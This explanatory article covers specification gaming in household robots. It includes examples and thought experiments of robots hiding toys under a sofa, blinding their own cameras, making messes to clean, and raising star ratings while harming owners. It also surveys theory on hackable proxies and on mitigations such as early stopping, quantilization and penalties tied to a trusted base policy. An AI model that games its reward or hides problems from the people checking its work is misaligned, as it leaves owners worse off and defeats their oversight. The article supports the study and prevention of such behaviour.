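# Specification gaming in household robots: when a satisfaction metric diverges from what the owner wants

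## Household robots, the objectives they are given, and what an owner wants

A household robot is a machine that does domestic work, such as vacuuming, folding laundry or putting things away. The disc-shaped vacuum cleaners on sale since the early 2000s mostly follow rules that an engineer wrote. Newer machines learn their behaviour from data, and to train them, somebody has to turn "a good job" into a target that a computer can count, such as a finished task, an empty floor or a satisfied customer. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the target without doing the job. It can raise a robot's ratings while leaving the household worse off.

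For example, a robot might tidy a living room while its owner is out. In the morning, fourteen toys lie on the floor and the sofa. A mug and a pile of letters are on the coffee table, and a half-finished jigsaw covers a tray by the window. The owner comes home at six, looks round the room and rates the robot from one to five stars on a phone. The manufacturer uses these ratings to train the next version of the software.

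Researchers describe such an arrangement with a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation: with a mug in the gripper and the kitchen door open, walk to the sink. The reward is the number that training tries to make large. A day's work consists of many small steps, and each step brings a reward, which may be zero. The return is the sum of those rewards over the day,

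r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where T is the number of steps. Training changes the policy so that the return rises on average. In the living room almost every step pays nothing. The stars arrive at the end, so the return is simply the number of stars.

The stars are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. They stand in for the true value of the outcome, meaning how good it is by the owner's own informed judgement. An owner who glances at a clear floor may give five stars, but might give two after finding the letters in a kitchen drawer and the jigsaw back in its box. True value corresponds to the later rating, because the owner then knows what the robot did. True value can't be measured directly, so the manufacturer has only the stars, some camera footage and perhaps a log of complaints.

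### Gaming is different from doing the job badly

In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Papers on learned rewards often call it reward hacking. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

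By definition, a robot can game a specification without planning to cheat. Training keeps whatever behavior raised the return. If flipping a block is easier to discover than stacking it, training produces a policy that flips the block, and the algorithm has worked as designed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore attribute the fault to the task specification. A household robot's owner cannot take a clever exploit as a good sign, although they note that someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm can.

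Specification gaming differs from incompetence, in which the score and the true value fall together. If a robot reaches for a toy train behind the sofa and its gripper slips, the owner sees the train still there and takes off a star. More practice should raise both the score and the true value. If the robot instead sweeps all fourteen toys under the sofa, where the owner does not look, it earns five stars for a bare floor, but the next person who wants the train will have trouble getting it. More practice will only make the robot sweep faster. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a proxy as hackable when some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

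An accidental scoring error is not gaming either. If a toy rolls under the sofa and the owner overlooks it, the robot can get a higher score than it should, but this becomes gaming only if training on such scores teaches the robot to leave toys there. Other cases are mediocre work, such as when a robot straightens the letters but mixes up their order. Krakovna's earlier collection of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), reserves the term for behaviour that is clearly a hack and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal.

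Surprising solutions range from brilliant to bad, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell which are which. For example, a robot that puts the toys in an empty drawer under the sofa might please one owner and anger another.

Making a robot more capable does not fix a wrong specification. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may still come close to the intended behaviour because it never finds the loophole, while a strong one finds an intricate solution far from what was intended. A dexterous robot has more ways to clear the floor, such as hiding toys under the sofa, than one that can only carry them to a basket.

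### The vacuum cleaner and the cleaning robot

The best-known household example is the vacuum cleaner in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, so it scores highest by picking up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and picking it up again. Russell and Norvig recommend measuring the state one wants, in this case a clean floor, rather than the activity expected to produce it. *Social Impact*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes a similar robot that is rewarded for cleaning messes and so makes messes to clean.

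Rewards that designers add only to help a robot learn can introduce the same flaw. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a home robot to explain reinforcement learning. The robot earns reward for moves that bring a mug closer to its goal, such as the sink, and loses reward for breaking it. Rewarding intermediate progress is called reward shaping. It speeds up learning, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can change which policy is best. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and never finished the race.

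Their warning has an exception, for shaping that is "potential-based", and the mug shows why. Let Φ be a number that grows as the mug gets nearer to the sink. If the robot earns every increase in Φ and pays nothing for decreases, it can carry the mug back and forth and collect on each forward leg. If instead each step pays the change in Φ, up or down, the payments over the day add up to

Φ(end) − Φ(start),

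provided later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A round trip then earns nothing. This is Russell and Norvig's advice in arithmetical form, since only the final position of the mug affects the total.

Rewarding a robot for a clean floor still requires a way to check that the floor is clean. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when its environment is free of messes. The robot might disable its vision so that it finds no messes, cover them with something it cannot see through, or hide when people are around who could point out new ones. The paper attributes this problem to goals that the robot can only partly observe. The designer wants a clean office but can reward only what the sensors register, such as the number of messes in view, which is also zero when the camera is disabled.

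*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a household robot that might blind itself by knocking a towel over its head, and another that breaks valuable objects because its objective rewards cleaning faster. The breakage is a side effect, a change to the home that the task did not require and the objective does not mention. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot whose designer wants everything put back where it belongs, but which is rewarded for minimising visible clutter. It could end up hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

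All of these are thought experiments. The one popular story about a real domestic machine is an anecdote from a hobbyist, who wrote online about connecting a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner, with a reward for speed and a penalty for each press of the bump sensors. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, because the bump sensors were all in front. The story is plausible, and the mechanism is the one Amodei and colleagues describe, in which a sensor covers only part of what matters, but no published experiment supports it. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 cases by April 2020, and the ones they describe come from games and simulated robots, not from homes. These cases are good evidence that learning systems exploit loose objectives, but they don't show how often domestic robots do.

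### What home robots can do in late 2026

The question hardly arose until recently, because general-purpose robots could not tidy a stranger's living room. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in homes that were new to it. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the test. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a model that had not trained on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour.

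*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's announcement, includes a breakdown by chore that is more useful than the headline number.

| Chore | A trial succeeds when | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | all 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | all four towels lie folded in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
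| Making a bed | both pillows and both duvet corners are at the head of the bed, with the duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The exact value for the last cell is 8.3%, though it appears as 9% in Figure's text and 8% in its chart. Tidying was the hardest of the three chores, and the robot failed at it more often than it succeeded.

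The test was strict in some ways. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 박정환 notes that the company also did not use results from the 30 homes to choose which saved version of the model to run, so it did not inflate the result by picking the version that happened to do best there. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained the model on each of the chores in other places.

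Figure was also testing its own product. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which reduces the risk of bias. According to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry say the model does not generalise at all. The counts support a narrower claim than either side's, that training on human behaviour made a large difference on three fixed chores in unfamiliar rooms.

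The tidying criterion is itself a proxy for what an owner wants. A trial succeeds when every toy is in the basket, and apart from the rule about safety interventions, the rest of the room does not count. A robot could succeed while leaving the jigsaw in pieces on the carpet, and it would fail if it missed one toy in an otherwise perfect room. The criterion also depends on the assumption that toys belong in a basket. It is sensible for an experiment, which needs a result that everyone can check, but as the sole training target it would leave out much of what an owner wants.

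At a 40% success rate, most failures in a tidying trial are presumably due to incompetence. That may change quickly. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, asks whether Figure can reach 95% within a few more months. As slipped grips and missed toys become rare, the gap between "all toys in the basket" and "a living room I am glad to come home to" will account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

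Household robots also still rely partly on human operators. 1X takes orders for NEO, a home humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and says US deliveries will start in 2026. According to Salvador, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Salvador points out that buyers need to know when an operator connects and what the robot records. Remote help also makes the evening rating harder to interpret. If an operator did half the tidying, a five-star rating partly reflects the operator's work, and a manufacturer that attributes it entirely to the robot's policy will train on inaccurate data.

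### Where a robot's objective comes from

These robots first learn much of what they do by copying people. Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores, and Koetsier puts the number of weekly contributors at 115,000. In imitation learning, training adjusts the policy until its actions resemble those in the recordings. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a page about the previous model, contrasts how the system learns its strategies directly from data with the older practice of engineering a specialised controller for each behaviour.

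Training a robot to copy people on film gives it no score to inflate, so it creates little pressure towards loopholes. However, the robot also copies their faults. If the people throw everything into one basket because they are being filmed and paid by the hour, the robot will learn to do the same. A score also tends to return when the manufacturer chooses which version to ship. If it trains ten versions of a policy and ships the one with the best ratings, it has optimised for ratings, though only across ten candidates.

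Reinforcement learning applies that pressure much more strongly. The robot attempts the task many times, and each attempt is labeled 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then makes the actions in attempts labeled 1 more likely. The label may come from a person, a sensor or, increasingly, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. In this case, the model is asked whether the room is tidy. Only the label determines which attempts are reinforced, so sweeping toys under the sofa is reinforced as much as putting them away if both are labeled 1.

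The owner mostly gives the robot instructions by talking. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that learned from human video alone to navigate cluttered rooms in response to conversational commands. With a general model of this sort, the objective is a sentence such as "tidy the living room", and what the robot does depends on what it learned in training to associate with such sentences. If the owner doesn't mention a jigsaw in the room, whether the robot leaves it intact depends on habits learned from other people's homes, unless the owner is there to correct it by hand or in words.

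A single robot can learn to move from videos, improve using success labels and take spoken instructions. If it boxes up the jigsaw, the cause may be the videos, the labels or the instruction, and nobody could tell which from that evening's star rating alone.

### What the owner wants

"What the owner wants" can mean more than one thing, though the discussion so far has not distinguished these meanings. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separated several things a person might mean by asking an AI system to do what people want. These can differ even when a robot is working in a single room.

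The narrowest interpretation of what an owner wants is the literal instruction. Under this interpretation, "Tidy the living room" covers the jigsaw, since a tray of loose cardboard is untidy by most definitions, and a robot that clears it away has obeyed. Gabriel worries that an owner could, like King Midas, get exactly what they asked for rather than what they wanted.

An owner's intention is more detailed than the objective the robot is given. An owner who wants a room tidied may intend the robot to put the toys away, take the mug to the kitchen and leave the jigsaw alone. A robot needs a good deal of background knowledge about homes to act on this intention, because the owner would never think to mention most of the details. Intentions can also rest on mistakes. An owner might intend the robot to throw out the pile on the coffee table, believing it to be junk mail, when there is a tax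 demand in the middle. A robot that carried out this intention would throw out the tax demand too.

Revealed preference infers what an owner wants from their choices rather than their words. If the owner has stepped over toys on the floor every evening for a week, they may not mind the toys being there. They may equally have been too tired to pick them up and want the robot to do it. Choices are often ambiguous in this way, and they cover only situations that have already come up, so a record of past evenings would not show what to do with the household's first jigsaw.

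Informed preference is what the owner would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. In this sense, the owner would want the tax demand kept. The definition of true value also uses this sense, but nobody observes informed preference, so someone has to estimate what a better-informed owner would say. If a robot acts on its own estimate against the owner's actual words, that estimate needs to be right.

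The last sense is interest, meaning what is good for the owner whether or not they want it. An older owner might be better off putting away a few light things each day to keep moving, and a robot that served this interest would leave some of the toys for them. Most people would find that intolerable in an appliance they had paid for. Gabriel treats the danger of paternalism as the main difficulty with this reading, which seems right. Interest is still a useful check on the other senses, because a robot may satisfy every preference its owner has, and be praised for it, while making the owner dependent on it.

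### What the usual scores track

A satisfaction score is any signal of the owner's contentment that a manufacturer uses to train or select behaviour. Amodei and colleagues explain that the ideal objective would be roughly how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so designers use quicker questions, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" The answers to these questions don't measure informed preference as closely as the user's judgement after a detailed inspection would.

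| Satisfaction score | What it records | Nearest of Gabriel's senses |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the evening | a verdict on the part of the room that the owner looked at | intention, as far as the owner can check it |
| Thumbs up or down | a reaction to one action | intention, for that moment |
| Smiles or tone of voice | passing mood, whatever its cause | none reliably |
| Absence of complaints | silence | revealed preference, weakly |
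| Renewed subscription | a choice to go on paying | revealed preference |

Silence is the weakest of these signals. An owner may not complain because the room is fine, because they have not yet missed the tax demand, or because the complaint form is long. A renewed subscription is stronger evidence, since NEO's costs $499 a month, but it arrives late and covers hundreds of tasks at once, so a training process could hardly use it to identify the jigsaw as the problem. Completion signals, such as an empty floor or a full basket, measure whether the robot carried out the instruction, in whatever literal form the designer gave it, rather than whether the owner is content.

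None of the common scores tracks the owner's informed preferences or interests. Both depend on facts the owner does not have when rating the robot, such as where the letters went. A manufacturer can track them more closely by asking again after a week, or by paying a few owners to inspect their homes thoroughly and using the results to calibrate the star ratings. Amodei and colleagues suggest a similar scheme that combines rare detailed evaluations with frequent simple ones, and in which the system also learns when the simple ones are trustworthy.

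### One rating, several people

Even a perfect measure of the owner's informed preference would leave out everyone else who uses the room. Suppose one parent wants a clear floor by six, the other is doing a jigsaw, and a child has laid out a toy train and wants to find it there tomorrow. They might rate clearing everything 5, 1 and 1 stars respectively, and clearing only what nobody is using 3, 5 and 5. If only the parent who wants a clear floor has the app, the manufacturer sees only the ratings of 5 and 3, and training favours clearing everything, which the other two dislike.

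Averaging everyone's star ratings reverses the result, 2.3 against 4.3. This is an improvement here, but not a general solution. On a scale that stops at one star, a misplaced cushion and a lost passport get the same rating, so two people's mild convenience can outweigh one person's serious loss. The average also mostly leaves out small children and guests, who seldom rate anything.

Amodei and colleagues touch on this when they discuss side effects. They see no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and want a system that understands the other people around it and does not harm their interests. In 2016 they judged that practical systems were a long way from that. Gabriel's list also includes values, meaning what a system morally ought to do as opposed to what its user would like. Values cover people with no claim on the robot, such as a downstairs neighbour who hears fourteen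 toys hit a basket at seven in the morning and will never see the app.

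## When a higher score means a worse result

A manufacturer that trains on star ratings needs to know whether the stars can go up while true value goes down. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no question. Write J_proxy(π) for the average return of a policy π under the proxy, and J_true(π) for its average return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the robot has two policies available, π and π′, such that

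J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

The rewards are unhackable if no change of policy can raise the score while lowering the true value. The definition leaves out the route that training takes from one policy to another, because learning algorithms are too erratic for anyone to predict that route.

### Three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. If the rewards are 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 4.

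Suppose the owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the manufacturer rewards only cleaning the attic, [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the manufacturer's reward and 2 on the true reward. A robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its score by 1 but leaves the owner with one fewer clean room, so this proxy is hackable.

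Now suppose the manufacturer rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, [1, 1, 0]. If one set of rooms scores higher than another, it contains at least one more rewarded room. The other set can make up at most one room by including the kitchen, so the higher-scoring set is never worth less to the owner. The two sets can be worth the same, as with the attic alone, which scores 1, and the kitchen alone, which scores 0. This proxy ignores a third of what the owner wants but is still safe, though only just. If the kitchen were worth 1.1 to the owner, the attic alone would still score higher than the kitchen alone but be worth less.

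A manufacturer can also simplify by giving every room the same weight. The resulting proxy, [1, 1, 1], counts clean rooms. Whether it is safe depends on how much the rooms differ in importance to the owner.

| Rooms cleaned | Score under [1, 1, 1] | Value if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] | Value if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
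| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2], the least valuable pair of rooms is worth 2.5 and the most valuable single room is worth 2, so cleaning more rooms always produces more value. With [1, 1.5, 3], the kitchen alone is worth 3, more than the attic and bedroom together at 2.5, even though the proxy scores the pair higher. The kitchen is the most important room in both cases, but raising its value from 2 to 3 is enough to make the proxy hackable.

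Skalse and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a score can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any one detail it includes. Suppose a score counts toys in the basket, and the owner values every toy equally. The score is safe only if the jigsaw, the letters and the mug together matter no more than a single toy, which few owners would accept.

The exact test checks that the proxy and the owner's values never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, and the paper found no simpler rule that replaces it. The living room has seventeen things in it, counting the letters as one, so there are 131,072 possible sets and about 8.6 billion pairs. A computer could check them all, but it would need the owner's value for every object, and a manufacturer that had those values would not need a proxy.

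### Policies that leave something to chance

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. Suppose instead that it cleans the attic on nine days out of ten, at random, and otherwise does nothing. Under [1, 1, 0] this scores 0.9 on average and is worth 0.9 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 and is worth 1. The proxy, which was safe when the robot always or never cleaned a room, is now hackable because switching from the kitchen to the attic raises the score but leaves the owner worse off.

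Counting rooms fails in the same way. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom on six days out of ten averages a score of 1.2 and a true reward of 1.5, while one that cleans only the kitchen every day has a lower score, 1, but a higher true reward, 2. A policy of cleaning only on some days is plausible because learning algorithms commonly try actions at random to find out what works.

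The general theorem applies to any environment, provided the robot may use any policy, including random ones. An unhackable proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

This is because, if two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. We can rescale the rewards so that the best policy earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin each morning, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. This mixture earns λ under either reward. Any other policy earns some amount α under the true reward and β under the proxy. If α and β differ, we can set λ halfway between them. The mixture then beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which makes the rewards hackable. So the rewards can be unhackable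 only if α equals β for every policy, in which case they rank all policies the same way.

In the three-room house, the true reward [1, 1, 1] counts every clean room, while the proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen. Cleaning everything is the best policy under both, and cleaning nothing is the worst. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day produces one clean room a day and has a proxy score of zero. A robot that cleans the whole house one day in six, and nothing on the other days, averages half a clean room a day and a proxy score of one third, so it scores higher than the first robot while cleaning half as much.

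The coin toss works only if the robot remembers the result all day. A robot that picks left or right afresh at every step of a hallway behaves differently from one that picks a direction and keeps to it, so Skalse and colleagues needed another proof for policies without memory. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. Small changes to the policy's probabilities can move these frequencies in every possible direction, and each return changes at a constant rate along any one of them. Unless both returns rise most steeply in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

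Considering only policies that already score well does not restore safety, because those policies can still vary slightly in every direction. Safety is possible with a finite list of policies, because every such list has an unhackable proxy that is simpler than, or at least different from, the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the finite-list result, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line.

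The same paper extends its negative result to robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Even with a perfect reward, a robot that wrongly predicts what happens when it tugs the tablecloth may prefer the worse of two plans. A finite list of policies does not guarantee safety in this case. The paper recovers a guarantee only by tolerating small errors and limiting how far ahead the robot plans.

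A guarantee that covers only two policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a reference policy and the policy that scores best under the repaired reward. This is much weaker than a guarantee across all policies, but it covers the comparison a manufacturer makes when deciding whether to replace last year's software.

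### How likely the harm is, and how large

Hackability means that at least one switch between the robot's possible policies is harmful. Training may not produce that switch, and the loss may be small even if it does. In the attic example, the owner loses a tenth of a room.

The definition also counts disagreements that hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest that later work could ignore disagreements below a certain size or weight each one by how likely training is to encounter it.

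Estimates of how often this happens come from experiments. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, drew a true reward and a series of proxies for each, and optimised the proxies harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In an earlier study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five.

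These rates can't be applied to homes, because Karwowski and colleagues drew their rewards at random and Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed ones, while a star rating is neither random nor deliberately flawed. The experiments do show that the drop is common enough to plan for and often follows a period in which the proxy seemed to work. A manufacturer could see real improvement for months and take it as evidence that its star ratings are trustworthy.

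### Goods that the score leaves out

Harm becomes much more certain when a score leaves out something the owner values and the robot has limited resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several goods and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one good means less of another. The person gives the robot a score that depends on only some of the goods, and the robot maximizes that score.

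If this process settles, every good that the metric omits ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by taking a little of it away and using the freed resources for a good that the metric counts, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of a good is worth less to the person, or uses more resources, than the one before. Giving up omitted goods for scored ones may therefore be worthwhile at first, but it eventually becomes a bad trade, however valuable the scored goods are. If at least one omitted good can fall far enough, the person's well-being ends up below any given level, whichever goods the score includes.

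Their worked example is an online content recommender with four goods. The same arithmetic applies to a robot that divides 100 minutes between clearing the floor and handling things with care, such as finding out where the letters belong and working around the jigsaw. Let the amount of each good be the square root of the minutes spent on it, and let the owner's value be the sum of the two amounts. The manufacturer scores only floor tidiness.

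| Minutes on the floor | Minutes on care | Score (tidiness) | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The owner benefits from the first thirty minutes that the robot moves from care to the floor. By eighty minutes that benefit is gone, and at a hundred the owner is much worse off than at the start, although the score has risen throughout. The loss stops growing there only because the robot has no more care time to move. In a real home, a hurried robot could do more harm than neglect would, for example by putting a passport in the recycling.

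How well the assumptions fit a home is debatable. Time and shelf space are limited, but the model assumes that every good competes with every other, and some household goods do not. For example, a clear floor is safer to cross in the dark, so a robot scored only on tidiness would also improve safety. The theorem is most convincing for goods that take the robot time, like care with the letters. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, also records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

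The paper's results are better for owners who keep revising the score. When the robot spends 20 minutes on the floor and 80 on care, moving one minute from care to the floor gains the owner about 0.11 in value and loses about 0.06, so scoring tidiness alone is right at that stage. At 50 minutes each, the gain and loss are equal, and the owner should either reward care as well or tell the robot to stop. An incomplete score can be good for a while if it covers whatever the owner currently gains most from and somebody changes it in time.

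Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates produce steady improvement under conditions that a home may not meet. The robot must cut back on care only when that frees time for tidying. Without this condition, the owner can't guarantee a better result than switching the robot off immediately would give. The robot must also not stop the owner from changing the score, and it must change the home slowly compared with how often the owner steps in.

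That last condition is hard to meet in the running example, because the owner rates the robot only once a day and taking a jigsaw apart takes a minute. Evening ratings could correct a slow drift, such as letters that get a little more muddled each week, but they come too late to prevent damage done in a single afternoon. The paper's other remedy is to hold the omitted goods constant, which is the idea behind penalties for side effects.

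### Stopping early

A manufacturer that can't write a complete score can still optimise less strongly for the one it has. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, lists three causes of reward hacking: strong optimisation, the compression of many values into a single number, and the way policies and their judges adapt to each other during training. Of these, the manufacturer has the most direct control over how strongly it optimises.

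The simplest way to optimise the proxy less is to end training before the true reward starts to fall, and Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to work out when that is. Each reward points in a direction in the space of possible behaviour, and the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. As long as the robot's behaviour can change freely in the proxy's direction, the true reward also rises if the angle is below 90 degrees. Eventually the behaviour reaches the limit of what is possible, and training can only move it along that limit. This still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

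For example, suppose the robot again has 100 minutes, and at first it spends 20 on the floor, 20 on care and 60 idle. The score counts minutes on the floor. The owner values a minute of care at 2 and a minute on the floor at 1, with no diminishing returns this time. Training first shifts the 60 idle minutes to the floor, which raises the value to the owner from 60 to 120. After that, the robot can only raise its score by taking minutes from care. If training continues until all 100 minutes go to the floor, the value drops to 100.

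The stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops training at the first change of direction where some true reward within that limit could start to fall. In the example, the angle is about 63 degrees, and moving along the time limit turns training 45 degrees away from the proxy's direction. The two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, so training stops at a value of 120, the peak.

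In Karwowski and colleagues' tests, this rule prevented the drop every time, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward. In the minutes example, if the owner actually valued a minute of care at only half a minute on the floor, the real angle would be about 27 degrees, and more floor time would raise the value from 90 to 100. A manufacturer that had allowed for 63 degrees would stop at 90 and miss that gain. If it allowed for too small an angle, it would keep training after the value had peaked.

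Nobody can measure the angle between the satisfaction metric and the true reward without knowing the true reward. A cruder method is to inspect a few homes thoroughly at intervals and stop optimizing when the results start to get worse. This method doesn't require knowing the angle, but it detects the drop only after it has begun, and only if the inspectors check the places where the problems are.

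### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, which limits a system's choice of action instead of having it pick the highest-scoring one. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, where nothing in its goal rules out causing a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes and tests a version that learns from human demonstrations.

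The robot starts with a collection of plans from a source that people trust, such as recordings of humans tidying living rooms. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q (say, the top tenth), and picks one of those at random. If q is 1, the robot imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan in the collection.

The advantage is that bad behavior can become only so common, because the robot chooses any given plan at most 1/q times as often as it occurs in the collection. If people push the toys under the sofa in one recording out of a thousand, a robot that picks from the top tenth will do so at most one time in a hundred. A robot that always takes the top-scoring plan might do so every day, because pushing them there is so quick. More generally, if harm that the score doesn't measure averages k per recording, it averages at most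 k/q for the robot.

Shipping the best-rated of ten software versions can make a bad habit at most ten times as likely as shipping one of the ten at random.

The guarantee weakens if people cut corners often. If one recording in ten shows someone pushing toys under the sofa, and those recordings are the fastest, they may make up the entire top tenth by speed. The guarantee also weakens when the robot makes a series of choices. If it quantilizes three decisions separately with q at one tenth, a particular bad sequence can become a thousand times as common, so it is better to choose among plans for the whole day.

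Carey points out that quantilization's guarantee depends on a limit to how much good the score can overlook. For example, people who stop to sort the letters rank lower on speed, so a robot that keeps only the top tenth of recordings discards theirs. If there is no limit to the benefits and harms the score can miss, quantilization guarantees nothing, and plain imitation is the only strategy that still offers a guarantee.

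Carey's experiments with quantilizers gave mixed results on three simulated tasks with misleading scores: a car that earned points for moving right when it should have driven to a finish line, a one-legged hopper that earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers kept adding points. In all three, quantilizers earned more true reward than a learner that maximised the score. But they were clearly better than imitation only on the hopper, and only when they kept the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

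The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help. Part of the trouble may be a shortage of data. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for the hopper, so the top 1% was only 38. A company with thousands of people filming their chores would have far more to choose from.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The approach with the most experimental support trains the robot on the score but penalizes it for departing from a policy that people already trust. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to such a base policy, which for a household robot could be the software already in people's homes. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy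 earns less true reward than the base policy does.

This is a more practical standard than hackability. It ignores harmless disagreements and sets a clear threshold: whether the new software gives the owner worse results than the old. It also accounts for proxies that look good until someone trains on them. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlated with short journeys under ordinary driving. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left the cars on the ramps standing still. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so the correlation did not reflect it. Likewise, if the current robot never puts toys under the sofa, a correlation between its stars and true value is little evidence that stars would track true value for a robot that does.

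Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the robot to maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new policy gets into situations that are rare under the base policy, and it grows steeply as those situations become more common. Suppose the base policy leaves toys under the sofa on 1% of days. Then √χ² is about 0.1 if the new policy does so on 2% of days, and about 4.9 if it does so on half of all days.

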